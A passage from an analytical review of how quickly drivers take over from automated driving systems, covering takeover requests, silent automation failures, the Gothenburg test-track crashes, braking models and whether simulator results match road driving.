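|---|---|---|---|
| Resume control | Watching the road | 4.57 s | 1.98–25.75 s |
| Resume control | Reading | 6.06 s | 3.18–20.99 s |
| Switch automation on | Not reading during automation | 4.20 s | 2.82–23.88 s |
| Switch automation on | Reading during automation | 4.41 s | 2.93–23.22 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time. But the slowest takeover, at 25.75 seconds, came from a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. That driver could probably have steered well before then, and more likely was waiting for a convenient moment or saw no reason to take over yet.

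Drivers also took nearly as long to switch the automation on as they took to resume control from it when they were not reading. Switching it on requires no preparation for driving, because the driver is driving already. Much of the 4.57 seconds was therefore probably spent listening to the message, deciding to comply and reaching for the button, which was on a tablet in the centre console. (Drivers could also override the automation with the wheel or pedals.)

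Eriksson concludes that carmakers should not use data from emergencies to decide how much notice to give before a planned handover, such as leaving the motorway. This seems right, since a driver who can take over in 3 seconds shouldn't have to do so every day. It would be just as wrong to use his range of takeover times to estimate how many drivers would miss a 10-second deadline in an emergency, because his participants had no deadline.

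On public roads, too, drivers adjust their response to the situation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers, along with vehicle data. They excluded takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. The drivers were supervising Level 2 systems, and often there was no takeover request from which to measure their response time. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

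Wang and Zhou instead modelled how hard drivers braked when closing on the vehicle in front, fitting the model to 822 takeovers. Drivers braked harder with greater "looming" (the closing speed divided by the remaining distance), at higher speeds and with shorter gaps. The model's predictions of the gap over the next 5 seconds were typically off by 1.34 metres. The result fits Summala's distinction, because the same people respond more strongly as the need grows. Many of the clips came from volunteers who use openpilot, software that can drive a car or record its factory system, and who may know their automation better than most motorists do.

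### What the driver is doing beforehand

A handheld device delays drivers more than other common tasks because they have to put it down or drop it and move their arms to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which changing arm posture took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead. Drivers whose eyes were closed before the request had a similar delay, taking 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers without a task, though few studies tested this.

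In the same meta-analysis, tasks that require hand movements, such as texting and tapping, made no difference to takeover time (the correlation was −0.01). A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), seems to contradict this. It grouped tasks by the combination of demands they make and found that tasks requiring drivers to look and think lengthened takeover times, and that tasks that also occupied their hands lengthened them more.

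The two results conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues recorded holding a device and moving the hands as separate features, so the delay from texting on a phone could be attributed to "handheld". Visual and manual tasks also usually occurred together (their correlation was 0.68), which makes it hard for any model to separate their effects. The 2024 meta-analysis treats the combination as its own category. Both results are consistent with occupied hands slowing drivers' responses. Neither establishes whether drivers respond more slowly when tapping on a fixed screen, with nothing to put down, than when just looking at it.

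Researchers also disagree about purely mental tasks. Liang and colleagues write that cognitively demanding tasks tend to lengthen takeover times, while Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect. The figures in Liang and colleagues' own review are closer to Zhang's result. They include results from an experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which younger and older drivers took over in light, medium and heavy traffic, with and without a phone conversation. The conversation added 0.15 seconds on average across the six comparisons, and in one comparison, the drivers on the phone took over faster. These figures don't measure the quality of the takeovers.

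### The type of signal

A purely visual request is a poor choice because the driver may not be looking at it, whereas she can notice a sound or vibration wherever she is looking. The within-study analysis gives a benefit of 1.41 seconds for both, but this may overstate the usual benefit. In an experiment by Yoon, Kim and Ji that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds with a visual request, 2.23 with a sound and 1.97 with both. Adding vibration brought the time to 1.95 seconds, which is practically the same. The results probably vary because the delay with a visual signal depends on how soon the driver happens to see it.

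According to the meta-regression of 51 studies, takeover alerts shorten takeover times by 64.7%. Zhang and colleagues found a reduction of only 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of the overall mean, when they compared having a request with having none. The difference in method may account for part of this gap. Zhang's figure is easier to interpret because it comes from experiments that tested both conditions, while a regression across studies also reflects any other differences between experiments with and without alerts.

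"Sound" is also a broad category. Zhang and colleagues grouped tones with spoken messages, although a tone ends almost immediately. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), a simulator experiment on hazards and mental load, the request was a 15-word sentence asking the driver to take control until the system could resume. It takes about 5 seconds to read aloud. Some drivers will act on the first few words and others will wait for the end, so the length of the message could affect the measured time.

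### Practice and anticipation

Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. They were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for instance because requests came at regular intervals. Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, 92 tested each driver several times, because recruiting people is expensive and comparing a person with herself is statistically efficient. The averages from these studies therefore include many responses from people who had just practised.

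An owner of a Level 3 car might drive for months without an urgent takeover request. When one comes, her response will probably be more like a study participant's first than a participant's fifth, so the 2.72-second average may be too short to use for her in safety estimates. Practice on the road could help somewhat. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a study of 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, found that they too became faster with exposure. But these were non-urgent takeovers from a traffic-jam system, and it is unclear how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to an emergency.

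Recent experiments still have each participant take over many times. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), from Delft University of Technology, each participant took over nine times. The traffic and the non-driving task varied, but the request always came on a straight road, 7 seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead, and between 30 and 60 seconds after the session began. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes one simulator study of time budgets with 37 participants and another of display types with 29. In both, the requests came at nearly fixed intervals.

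*Steering through Time* (2026) varied the hazard and the task separately. Its 38 participants, recruited through Villanova University, faced two hazards, a crash scene and an unexpected pedestrian. They met each hazard with no task, during a phone conversation, and during a "2-back" task, in which they had to compare each item they heard with the one two places earlier. Each participant therefore met the unexpected pedestrian three times, and the surprise must have worn off a little by the third.

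Studies that give each driver nine takeover requests are well suited to testing whether a phone conversation slows people down, because each driver's responses can be compared with and without the conversation. They are much less useful for measuring how long an unsuspecting driver takes. The first takeover is the best measure of that, and its result is obscured when it is averaged with the other eight.

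### Other traffic

The later syntheses differ most clearly from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis on the effect of traffic. In the 2019 analysis, drivers took about half a second longer to respond when there was other traffic, presumably because they had to check where it was. In the meta-regression of 51 studies, each step from free-flowing to heavy traffic shortened takeover times by 10.8%. The researchers attribute this to drivers being more alert.

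Different definitions may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether drivers had to take other vehicles into account when choosing what to do, but traffic can be heavy even when no other car affects that choice. Comparing studies is also difficult because experiments with heavy traffic may involve more urgent situations or a different kind of warning.

Körber and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment that changed only the traffic. Among drivers not on the phone, younger ones took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, and older ones in 2.41 and 3.41 seconds. Heavy traffic slowed both age groups by similar amounts when they were on the phone. This supports Zhang and colleagues, at least for urgent takeovers in which the driver may need to move into the next lane. Alertness might still make drivers faster in busy traffic when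 they only have to keep going straight.

The meta-regression also links urgent requests to takeover times 36.7% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency makes drivers faster. The two may be measuring different things, since Zhang's "urgency" describes how soon something bad will happen, while an "urgent request" could describe the style of the alert. The regression may also separate urgency from the time budget, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately combined. Neither explanation is certain, but a general rule that urgency slows drivers down would be hard to reconcile with the experiments that vary the time budget, or with the meta-regression's own result that more time makes drivers slower.

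### Age

Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time in the six studies that compared age groups directly, although some of the age gaps were large, such as 20 versus 70 years, and older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. Across all studies, conditions with older participants had somewhat longer times, but the kinds of experiment also differed, because universities with simple simulators tend to recruit students and companies with expensive ones tend to recruit middle-aged drivers.

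Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times mostly reflect motivation. An older driver may react more slowly but, being more cautious, take over promptly even when she could wait. She may also be less absorbed in her non-driving task.

Individual experiments disagree on whether older drivers respond more slowly. Körber and colleagues' older drivers were about as fast as the younger ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, which involved reading and low urgency, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Age might matter more when the driver has been reading or when there is no hurry, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell. Newer experiments often can't resolve the question because their participants are young. The 41 participants in the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*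 (2026) were between 20 and 35, with an average age of 23. Zhang and colleagues could only recommend research on drivers over 80.

### Slow groups also vary more

Zhang and colleagues had both the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times for 397 of the 520 conditions. The two were closely correlated (0.82). The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was 0.73. The participants who braked for a stop sign had a mean of 0.87 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 19.8 and 9.3 seconds for those with the 60-second countdown.

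This is what we would expect if the conditions of a takeover multiply every driver's time by roughly the same factor. If three drivers take 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and holding a phone makes each of them 50% slower, they will take 3, 4.5 and 6. The mean and the spread both rise by half. The slowest driver loses 2 seconds, while the average driver loses 1.5. A condition that adds half a second to the mean may therefore add considerably more for the drivers who were already closest to being late.

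The correlation gives an analyst some idea of the spread when a paper reports only a mean, but it is a much poorer guide to the most extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver who has fallen asleep, whose takeover time might be longer than 99.999% of all others. Most experiments are far too small to include such a driver by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a generally safe time budget.

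## When automation fails without a warning

A driver learns from a takeover request that something is wrong and that she has to deal with it. If the automation fails silently, she must notice the fault or the hazard herself, recognise that the automation will not handle it, and then act.

The middle step hardly exists in manual driving. Someone driving manually towards a stationary car knows that nobody else will brake. A Level 2 driver looking at the same car may have seen the system brake for traffic hundreds of times, so it is natural for her to wait to see whether it will brake again. If it doesn't, the wait adds to her response time.

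Evidence on how drivers respond in critical situations comes mainly from studies of automation that asks them to take over. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews by McDonald and colleagues and by Mole and colleagues on this point, and reanalyzes experiments in which the automation made no such request.

### Drivers who watched the hazard and still hit it

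Victor, Tivesten and colleagues first published these experiments in 2018 as *Automation expectation mismatch*. Pipkorn and colleagues re-analysed the second and third, which had 76 participants in total.

The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg, in a Wizard of Oz set-up with a safety driver in the back seat. For 30 minutes the car followed a robot-controlled vehicle at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic, and the automation worked almost perfectly. The researchers had told the participants to supervise the system continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and had explained what it could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixteen participants got this information in writing and the other 60 in classroom training.

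A test leader, also in the back seat, watched the participants' eyes on video. If a participant looked away repeatedly or for too long, the test leader triggered a dashboard message to watch the road. Participants who ignored it got stronger reminders, for example with a sound or a red icon.

After half an hour, the Volvo came over a crest and an object became visible in its lane, about 206 metres or 11 seconds ahead. For some participants it was a garbage bag and for others an inflatable car. About 3 seconds later, the vehicle in front hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane when the Volvo was about 3 seconds from the object. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

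Of the 76 participants, 21 hit the object. That is 28%, although both papers' result is often given as "one-third".

| Group | Drivers | Crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable car | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Garbage bag | 46 | 13 | 28% |
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Free to take hands off | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| High trust that the car would handle it | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 | 0% |

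All but one of the 76 participants, including those who crashed, kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. Yet about half of those who crashed never steered, a third never put a hand on the wheel, and none braked.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to act. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said so, even though the researchers had told them that the system could not deal with objects in the lane. 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late.

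The timing fits this account. Pipkorn and colleagues checked the videos for the first sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or a driver stretching her neck to see better. Participants with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before the object. But those with high trust steered only 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust, so the difference arose after they had noticed something unusual.

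The evidence on trust is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers asked about trust after the event. A driver who sat still while her car hit something may well explain this to herself as trust in the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not proof of a cause. High trust cannot be the whole explanation, since 25 of the 46 participants who reported it avoided the object.

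The participants also knew they were in an experiment, with two staff members behind them. Some may have trusted the researchers, rather than the automation, to keep the car from hitting anything. An owner alone in her car would not have that reassurance, although she might have months of good experience with the system instead of 30 minutes.

### Whether it helps to hold the wheel

Many Level 2 cars check that drivers are holding the wheel, on the assumption that this keeps them ready to act. The Gothenburg experiments tested that assumption. Thirty participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than 5 seconds, and a sound was added after 10 seconds. When the critical scene began, 28 of the 30 were holding the wheel.

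The rule made no detectable difference. Among the 60 participants who had received classroom training, those with the rule typically steered 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, slightly later than those without it, who steered 1.6 seconds before. The difference was not statistically significant. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

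This makes sense if the drivers were waiting for the car to act. Holding the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, which helps only a driver who has already decided to steer.

Pipkorn and colleagues limit their conclusion to stationary objects in the lane. Holding the wheel may help more when the steering goes wrong, because the driver can feel the wheel turn the wrong way and may correct it by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car drifted out of its lane without a warning. More drivers intervened successfully if the system had made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road. Holding the wheel also makes it harder to use a phone.

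### Failures that drivers had been told to expect

In one simulator experiment, by contrast, every driver responded to every silent failure. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) had 30 people supervise an automated car on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched off 12 times per person, 6 times in each of two drives. The only signs were a changed dashboard symbol and a very slight sideways movement, which the researchers produced by turning the steering wheel 0.2 degrees.

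In one drive, the participants read out words that appeared on roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. They took over after about 1.5 seconds on average with the signs alone and 2.2 seconds with the arrows as well. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its text and its conclusions all describe the arrows as slowing people down.)

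Both averages are shorter than the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found across experiments that mostly gave a request. But Louw and colleagues had told participants in writing that the automation would fail without warning and that they should resume control as soon as they noticed, so the shorter times do not show that drivers do better without a request. The failures came every one to three minutes, and average response times fell from 2.2 seconds at the first failure of a given kind to 1.6 at the third, which suggests that participants were learning to anticipate the failures.

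The perfect response rate is also partly a result of the study's design. No obstacle lay ahead, so slow drivers had as long as they needed to respond. In Gothenburg, the trial ended after 11 seconds whether or not the driver had acted. If Louw and colleagues had put a garbage bag in the road 2 seconds after each failure, some of the late responses would have become collisions.

Even without obstacles, some takeovers were unsafe. In 50 of 356 cases (14%), the centre of the car crossed into another lane before the driver switched the automation back on. Thirty-five of these happened when participants also had the arrows task, and the other 15 in the drive in which they mostly watched the road.

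Drivers may cope better with failures they can predict. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 participants to identify situations in which the automation would predictably fail, and compared these failures with unpredictable ones, such as a mechanical fault. Participants changed how they monitored the road before the predictable failures, and put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. But the Gothenburg participants also knew that the car could not handle objects in its lane, and more than a quarter of them crashed. Knowing a limit in general may not be enough if the driver fails to connect it with the object ahead, or has come to doubt it after half an hour of faultless driving.

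Drivers' responses also seem to depend on how much the automation does and how badly it fails. Strand, Nilsson and colleagues tested 36 drivers in a moving simulator in which the automation failed to slow the car properly (*Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, 2014). Drivers performed worse with highly automated driving than with semi-automated driving, which left them more to do. They also handled complete failures to brake worse than partial ones. In this experiment, the extra time that partial braking gave drivers apparently outweighed any false reassurance they took from the car already slowing.

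### When a silent failure begins

When automation fails silently, there is no warning tone to mark the start of the takeover time, so researchers have to choose a starting point. That choice can change the result more than anything the driver does. For example, a driver in the Gothenburg experiments might begin to steer when 1.5 seconds away from the object, which is close to the typical time.

| The clock starts when | Time left before the object | Her response time |
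|---|---|---|
| The object first appears over the crest | 11 s | 9.5 s |
| She first shows surprise | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
| The vehicle in front begins to swerve | 3.5 s | 2.0 s |
| The object is fully visible again | 2.5 s | 1.0 s |

All four starting points are defensible. The first is the earliest moment she could have responded, but it includes about 5 seconds when the vehicle in front blocked her view of the object. The last leaves out everything she could have learned from her first look at the object.

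The driver's response could not be timed from the onset of a fault, because the Volvo just continued to do what it had been doing. Pipkorn and colleagues call this a "system limitation" and keep the term "silent failure" for systems that do not work as designed. The distinction matters for deciding who is to blame, but it makes little difference to a driver who gets no warning in either case.

Louw and colleagues knew when the fault began because they caused it. But drivers cannot respond to a fault until they can see or feel its effects. Participants took 2.4 seconds to respond on straight sections and 1.5 seconds on curves. On a curve, the car soon pointed visibly in the wrong direction, whereas on a straight road it carried on much as before. Part of the difference therefore comes from how long the fault took to become noticeable. The faster responses were not safer, since 32 of the 50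 lane departures happened on curves.

A researcher with an eye tracker can measure response time from the moment the driver first looks at the hazard. This separates the time the driver takes to notice it from the time she takes to decide. But a driver who looks at her phone for 4 seconds and brakes 1 second after looking up will have a response time of 1 second, and one who never looks up will have no measurable response time.

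The dispute over the starting point is less serious than it appears for estimating how often the human backup fails. The estimate depends on whether the driver acted before it was too late, so the analyst can use any starting point as long as she measures the time budget from there too. In every row of the table, the driver steers with 1.5 seconds left. The estimate can be wrong if she compares a response time from one study with a time budget that someone else measured from a different event.

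Drivers who never respond have no response time, no matter when timing starts. Pipkorn and colleagues recorded drivers who never steered as if they had steered at the moment of impact. This keeps them in the data but makes them indistinguishable from drivers who steered at the last instant.

### Inattention and over-trust

The most familiar explanation for a late response is that the driver was not looking. If this were the main problem, drivers would look at the hazard late but then respond about as quickly as anyone else, and reminders to watch the road would prevent most late responses.

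Inattention does not easily explain the Gothenburg crashes, because the drivers had their eyes on the object, but it may have played a part earlier. Just before the crest, the participants who went on to crash were looking at the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. In a further analysis, Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Drivers who trust the automation have less reason to watch the road, so their inattention may have resulted from trust rather than being a separate cause of the crashes.

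If over-trust explains the delay, the delay should come mainly after the driver has seen the hazard and should depend on what she thinks the automation will do. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found a pattern of this kind. Drivers supervising a hands-off Level 2 system made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed. For a pedestrian approaching from the left, however, automation affected how soon drivers looked only in the version where the pedestrian never became a hazard, and the paper suggests this was a chance result.

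Over-trust describes what the driver believes. To predict how long she will wait, researchers also need a model of how she decides to brake.

### Slow accumulation of evidence

In an evidence-accumulation model, a driver gathers evidence from moment to moment that she needs to brake, and she brakes once the total reaches a threshold. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, used this idea to model drivers whose adaptive cruise control fails to respond when the vehicle in front brakes. The main evidence is looming (closing speed over distance), which the driver perceives from how fast the vehicle ahead grows in her view. The evidence *A* builds up as follows:

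d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *ε*(*t*) − *m* + noise

Here *ε* is the looming the driver sees minus the looming she expected. The gain, *k*, is the weight she gives to this difference, and *m* stands for all other evidence for or against braking. She brakes when *A* reaches 1.

The model becomes easier to interpret if we leave out *m* and the noise. For a driver who expects no looming, the evidence then depends only on how much the gap has shrunk, from *d*<sub>0</sub> at the start to *d* now:

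*A* = *k* · ln(*d*<sub>0</sub>/*d*)

A driver brakes when the gap to the vehicle ahead has shrunk from *d*<sub>0</sub> to *d* = *d*<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>−1/*k*</sup>, where *k* is the gain. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues estimated a gain of 4.8 for people using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes by itself. With that gain, a driver brakes when the gap has shrunk by 19%. If she is travelling at 100 km/h, 69 metres behind a van that brakes at 3.5 m/s², she brakes about 2.7 seconds after the van does.

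The paper offers two reasons why a driver with adaptive cruise control would brake later. In the "lower gain" model, monitoring the system makes her less alert, so the same amount of looming has less effect on her. The estimated gain falls to 1.6, and in the simplified version she waits until the gap has shrunk by 46%, which takes about 4.3 seconds. This model does not take her beliefs about the system into account.

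In the "looming prediction" model, the driver is as alert as before, with a gain of 4.8, but she expects the car to brake. Even a working adaptive cruise control system lets the gap close a little before the car has slowed down, so she expects some looming and responds only to looming beyond that. In the simplified version, this over-trust means she brakes when the gap is 19% smaller than it would have been with a working system.

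The two models differ on how much the delay caused by automation should shrink when the van brakes harder and the situation becomes more urgent. It should shrink clearly if the delay comes from low alertness, but much less if it comes from expectation.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had 49 people follow a van in a simulator, first with ordinary cruise control and then with adaptive cruise control. The van braked six times in each drive, and the adaptive system failed to respond the third and sixth times. Participants braked later in these failures than with ordinary cruise control, and they braked sooner when the van slowed harder. They were also quicker at the second failure than at the first.

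The results do not settle which model is right. The delay shrank somewhat with harder braking, as the lower gain model predicts, but not by a statistically significant amount. That model also fitted the data better on the Akaike information criterion (260.4 against 266.4, where lower is better), mostly because it came closer to the wide spread of braking times. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues count the model's extra estimated parameter against it, which is a little harsh because the criterion already includes a penalty for extra parameters.

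The participants' accounts suggest that unmet expectations were the more common cue. When asked what first alerted them to a failure, 27 of the 49 said that the car had not braked as they expected, and another 12 said that the van had come too close. Nine noticed no failure, although the statistics imply that all 49 braked. Some drivers can apparently take over in time without realising that the automation has failed.

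Both explanations could be true at once, but some of the delay could also come from tiredness after the first drive, because everyone drove with adaptive cruise control second. Average braking times are also a weak test of whether drivers accumulate evidence, because an older model by Seppelt and Lee, in which the driver simply brakes 1.5 seconds after the time to collision has fallen to 4 seconds, predicts very similar times.

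The models' original predictions were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had set the gain using earlier experiments in which the first emergency took drivers by surprise, whereas their own participants repeatedly faced a braking van. They suggest that the participants' practice was one reason for the error. Practice also shortens responses to takeover requests.

Neither model easily explains why some Gothenburg participants did nothing. In the simplified version, the evidence grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so every driver eventually reaches the threshold, if only just before impact. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that some participants were following the drive in a general way without predicting how quickly an object ahead should appear to grow, which would leave them with no prediction error to accumulate.

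On this view, a warning would help by prompting drivers to start predicting. In later tests of the same scene, a takeover request before the vehicle in front swerved away reduced the crash rate to zero. But over-trust would also explain this result, because a driver who has been asked to take over no longer expects the car to act.

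## Whether responses in experiments match responses on the road

Almost all the takeover times so far come from people who knew they were in an experiment. Whether the results apply to ordinary drivers depends on what an analyst uses them for.

An experiment has absolute validity if it produces the same values as the road, so that a response that takes 3 seconds in a simulator also takes 3 seconds on a motorway. It has relative validity if differences between conditions have the same direction in both places. For example, texting might slow drivers' responses in the simulator and on the road, but by different amounts. Relative validity is enough for a carmaker choosing between two warning tones, but an analyst estimating how many drivers will miss a 10-second deadline needs absolute validity.

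### The same request in a simulator and on a motorway

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared the 26 drivers in the Southampton simulator, who had no obstacle to avoid, with 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways with Autopilot on. An iPad beside the Tesla's instruments gave the same visual and spoken requests as the simulator, at the same intervals. As in the simulator, drivers could wait to respond until they felt it was safe.

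| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming control, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Resuming control, range | 1.97–25.75 s | 1.21–15.41 s |
| Switching automation on, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |
| Switching automation on, range | 2.82–23.88 s | 1.33–25.16 s |

Drivers resumed control about 1.5 seconds sooner on the road than in the simulator, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton think the main reason is the driving environment, partly because drivers perceive more risk on a real road. They point out that earlier research on other in-car tasks found differences of a similar size.

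But the two groups also differed in other ways. The simulator drivers had to press a touchscreen button, which was the only way to switch the automation off, according to the paper. The Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. They had also taken extra driver training for insurance purposes and had used driver assistance before, unlike the simulator drivers. Drivers on the road also switched the automation on about a second faster. Perceived danger doesn't explain that well, since it gives drivers no obvious reason to hand over control sooner. The stalk and the drivers' experience may therefore explain much of the difference.

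Eriksson, Banks and Stanton claim strong relative validity. They paired each road driver with a simulator driver of similar age, sex and experience, sorted the times in each setting from shortest to longest, and found a correlation of 0.97 for resuming control. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because sorting discards who took how long and why. Suppose simulator drivers take 3 seconds without a task, 4 when reading and 5 when texting, while road drivers take 4, 3 and 2. The order of the conditions is reversed, but the sorted times are 3, 4, 5 and 2, 3, 4, which correlate perfectly.

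The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. It doesn't show that a condition that slows drivers in the simulator also slows them on the road. The only comparison of this kind in the data goes against relative validity, though the differences are too small to mean much. In the simulator, drivers took longer to resume control than to switch the automation on, while on the road they took slightly less time.

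### Where drivers look after a request on a public road

For *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) recorded 30 Volvo employees in ordinary traffic around Gothenburg. None of them was a test driver or worked directly on automated driving. The study used a Wizard of Oz car, in which a person in the back seat did the driving that participants believed was automated. Participants could see this driver's head and shoulders, so the researchers told them that the driver was supervising the automation and would intervene only if necessary.

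Each participant had four stretches of automated driving lasting 4 to 6 minutes, during which they could read or use a phone. Each stretch ended with a tone, a message on the instrument display and a bar that shrank over 6 seconds. To take over, participants had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds. For every tenth of a second of video, the team coded where the participant was looking.

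| Period | Median share of time looking at the road ahead |
|---|---|
| Manual driving | 75% |
| Automated driving, last 30 s before the request | 41% |
| First 6 s after the request | 34% |
| 15–30 s after the request | 71% |

At the request, 37% of participants' gaze was on the road. One second later, this had fallen to 8%, because most were looking at the instrument display. Drivers returned to their normal level of attention about 15 seconds after the request. A driver who takes over after 2.7 seconds, the average in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, might therefore control the car while still looking mainly at the dashboard.

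The 15 seconds are partly due to this car's display, which showed both the countdown and the progress of the button press, so participants had good reason to look at it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest projecting the message onto the windscreen, but warn that drivers might then look at the message instead of the road beyond it.

A second paper, *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), appears to cover the same drives. It reports that every participant switched off the automation within 10 seconds, and that in 72% of cases they looked at the instrument display before doing anything else. It is encouraging that nobody failed to respond, but 10 seconds is longer than the countdown, and the requests did not come in an emergency.

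### How the experimental setting could bias the results

Experiments differ from ordinary driving in several ways that could bias the results, and not all in the same direction.

| In experiments | Likely bias in takeover time | Likely bias in missed takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants expect a takeover | Too short | Too few |
| Failures come within minutes | Too short | Too few |
| No one can be hurt | Too long | Too many |
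| Sessions are short | Too short | Too few |
| Samples are small and often drawn from students or staff | Uncertain | Often none, by chance |

### Expected and frequent takeovers

Participants usually know that they will have to take over, and many have practised. Those in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) had a ten-minute practice drive to get used to the simulator and the takeover process. This reduces differences caused by learning during the experiment, but even the first recorded takeover then comes from someone who has practised. *Your Interface, Your Control* acknowledges that its reaction times may be shorter than those on the road, where drivers have to intervene less often, and that some participants could roughly predict when the takeover request would come.

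The best evidence of this bias is that drivers respond about a second faster to their second takeover than to their first. On the road in Gothenburg, however, drivers' attention after the request was about the same for all four requests, and their response was more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with repetition. The participants had already practised taking over several times, both standing still and on a short drive, so this result doesn't show that surprise is unimportant.

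Whether takeovers are rarer on the road than in experiments depends on the system. The American motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested Level 2 cars on the road and counted 533 notable events, such as a car responding poorly when another cut in. The driver intervened in 451 of them (85%). Notable events occurred every 6.7 minutes on average with systems that require hands on the wheel, and every 20.1 minutes with hands-off systems. AAA's distances imply an average speed of only about 21 mph, so the rates may differ on a clear motorway.

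Some Level 2 drivers therefore intervene about as often as participants in an experiment. But these drivers rarely experience an emergency in which the car does nothing and a late response means a crash.

The effect of waiting months instead of minutes for an emergency is largely a guess. To measure it directly, researchers would have to let people drive for months and then stage a single emergency. They could hardly do this safely on a public road, and each driver could be surprised only once. The bias in experiments probably grows as automation improves, because drivers get less practice and have more reason to expect the car to cope.

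### The absence of danger

A driver in a simulator knows that a collision won't hurt her, so she may respond later or less often than she would on the road. The faster responses in the Tesla fit this explanation. So does a prediction model in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), in which drivers took over faster in more realistic simulators. But laboratories with more realistic simulators may also run different experiments, which could also explain the shorter times.

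Drivers' gaze matches less well between simulator and road. Participants in Gothenburg looked at the road 41% of the time during automated driving, compared with 54% in an earlier simulator experiment that Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten cite. This is the opposite of what we would expect if real danger made people more careful. The participants may have felt safe because they thought someone in the back seat was watching, so the result does not show how they would behave alone.

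Tests in more realistic settings give some reason for optimism about takeovers when the request is timely. In her doctoral thesis, Pipkorn concludes that drivers who got a request before a hazard arose generally handled it about as well as drivers in a baseline condition, and that the effects of automation are less severe than they had previously seemed. The crashes on the Gothenburg test track, which also involved a real, moving car, are a reason not to extend this conclusion to silent failures.

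### Short sessions, drowsiness and sleep

The participants in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) drove and texted only for short periods, and the paper warns that people might behave differently over longer ones. But many real periods of automation are also short. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, which analysed 47 vehicles, found that Level 2 features were active for an average of 7.2 minutes in trips of 22.8 minutes. A session of a few minutes may therefore represent a commute fairly well, but it can't represent the third hour of a motorway drive at night.

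Long, uneventful drives could make drivers bored or drowsy. According to a report published by VDA, the German carmakers' association, experiments have mostly given drivers demanding tasks, although having too little to do might be just as dangerous. Not all experiments with long periods of automation have found that the resulting tiredness makes takeovers worse, and the situation the driver has to handle can matter more than tiredness.

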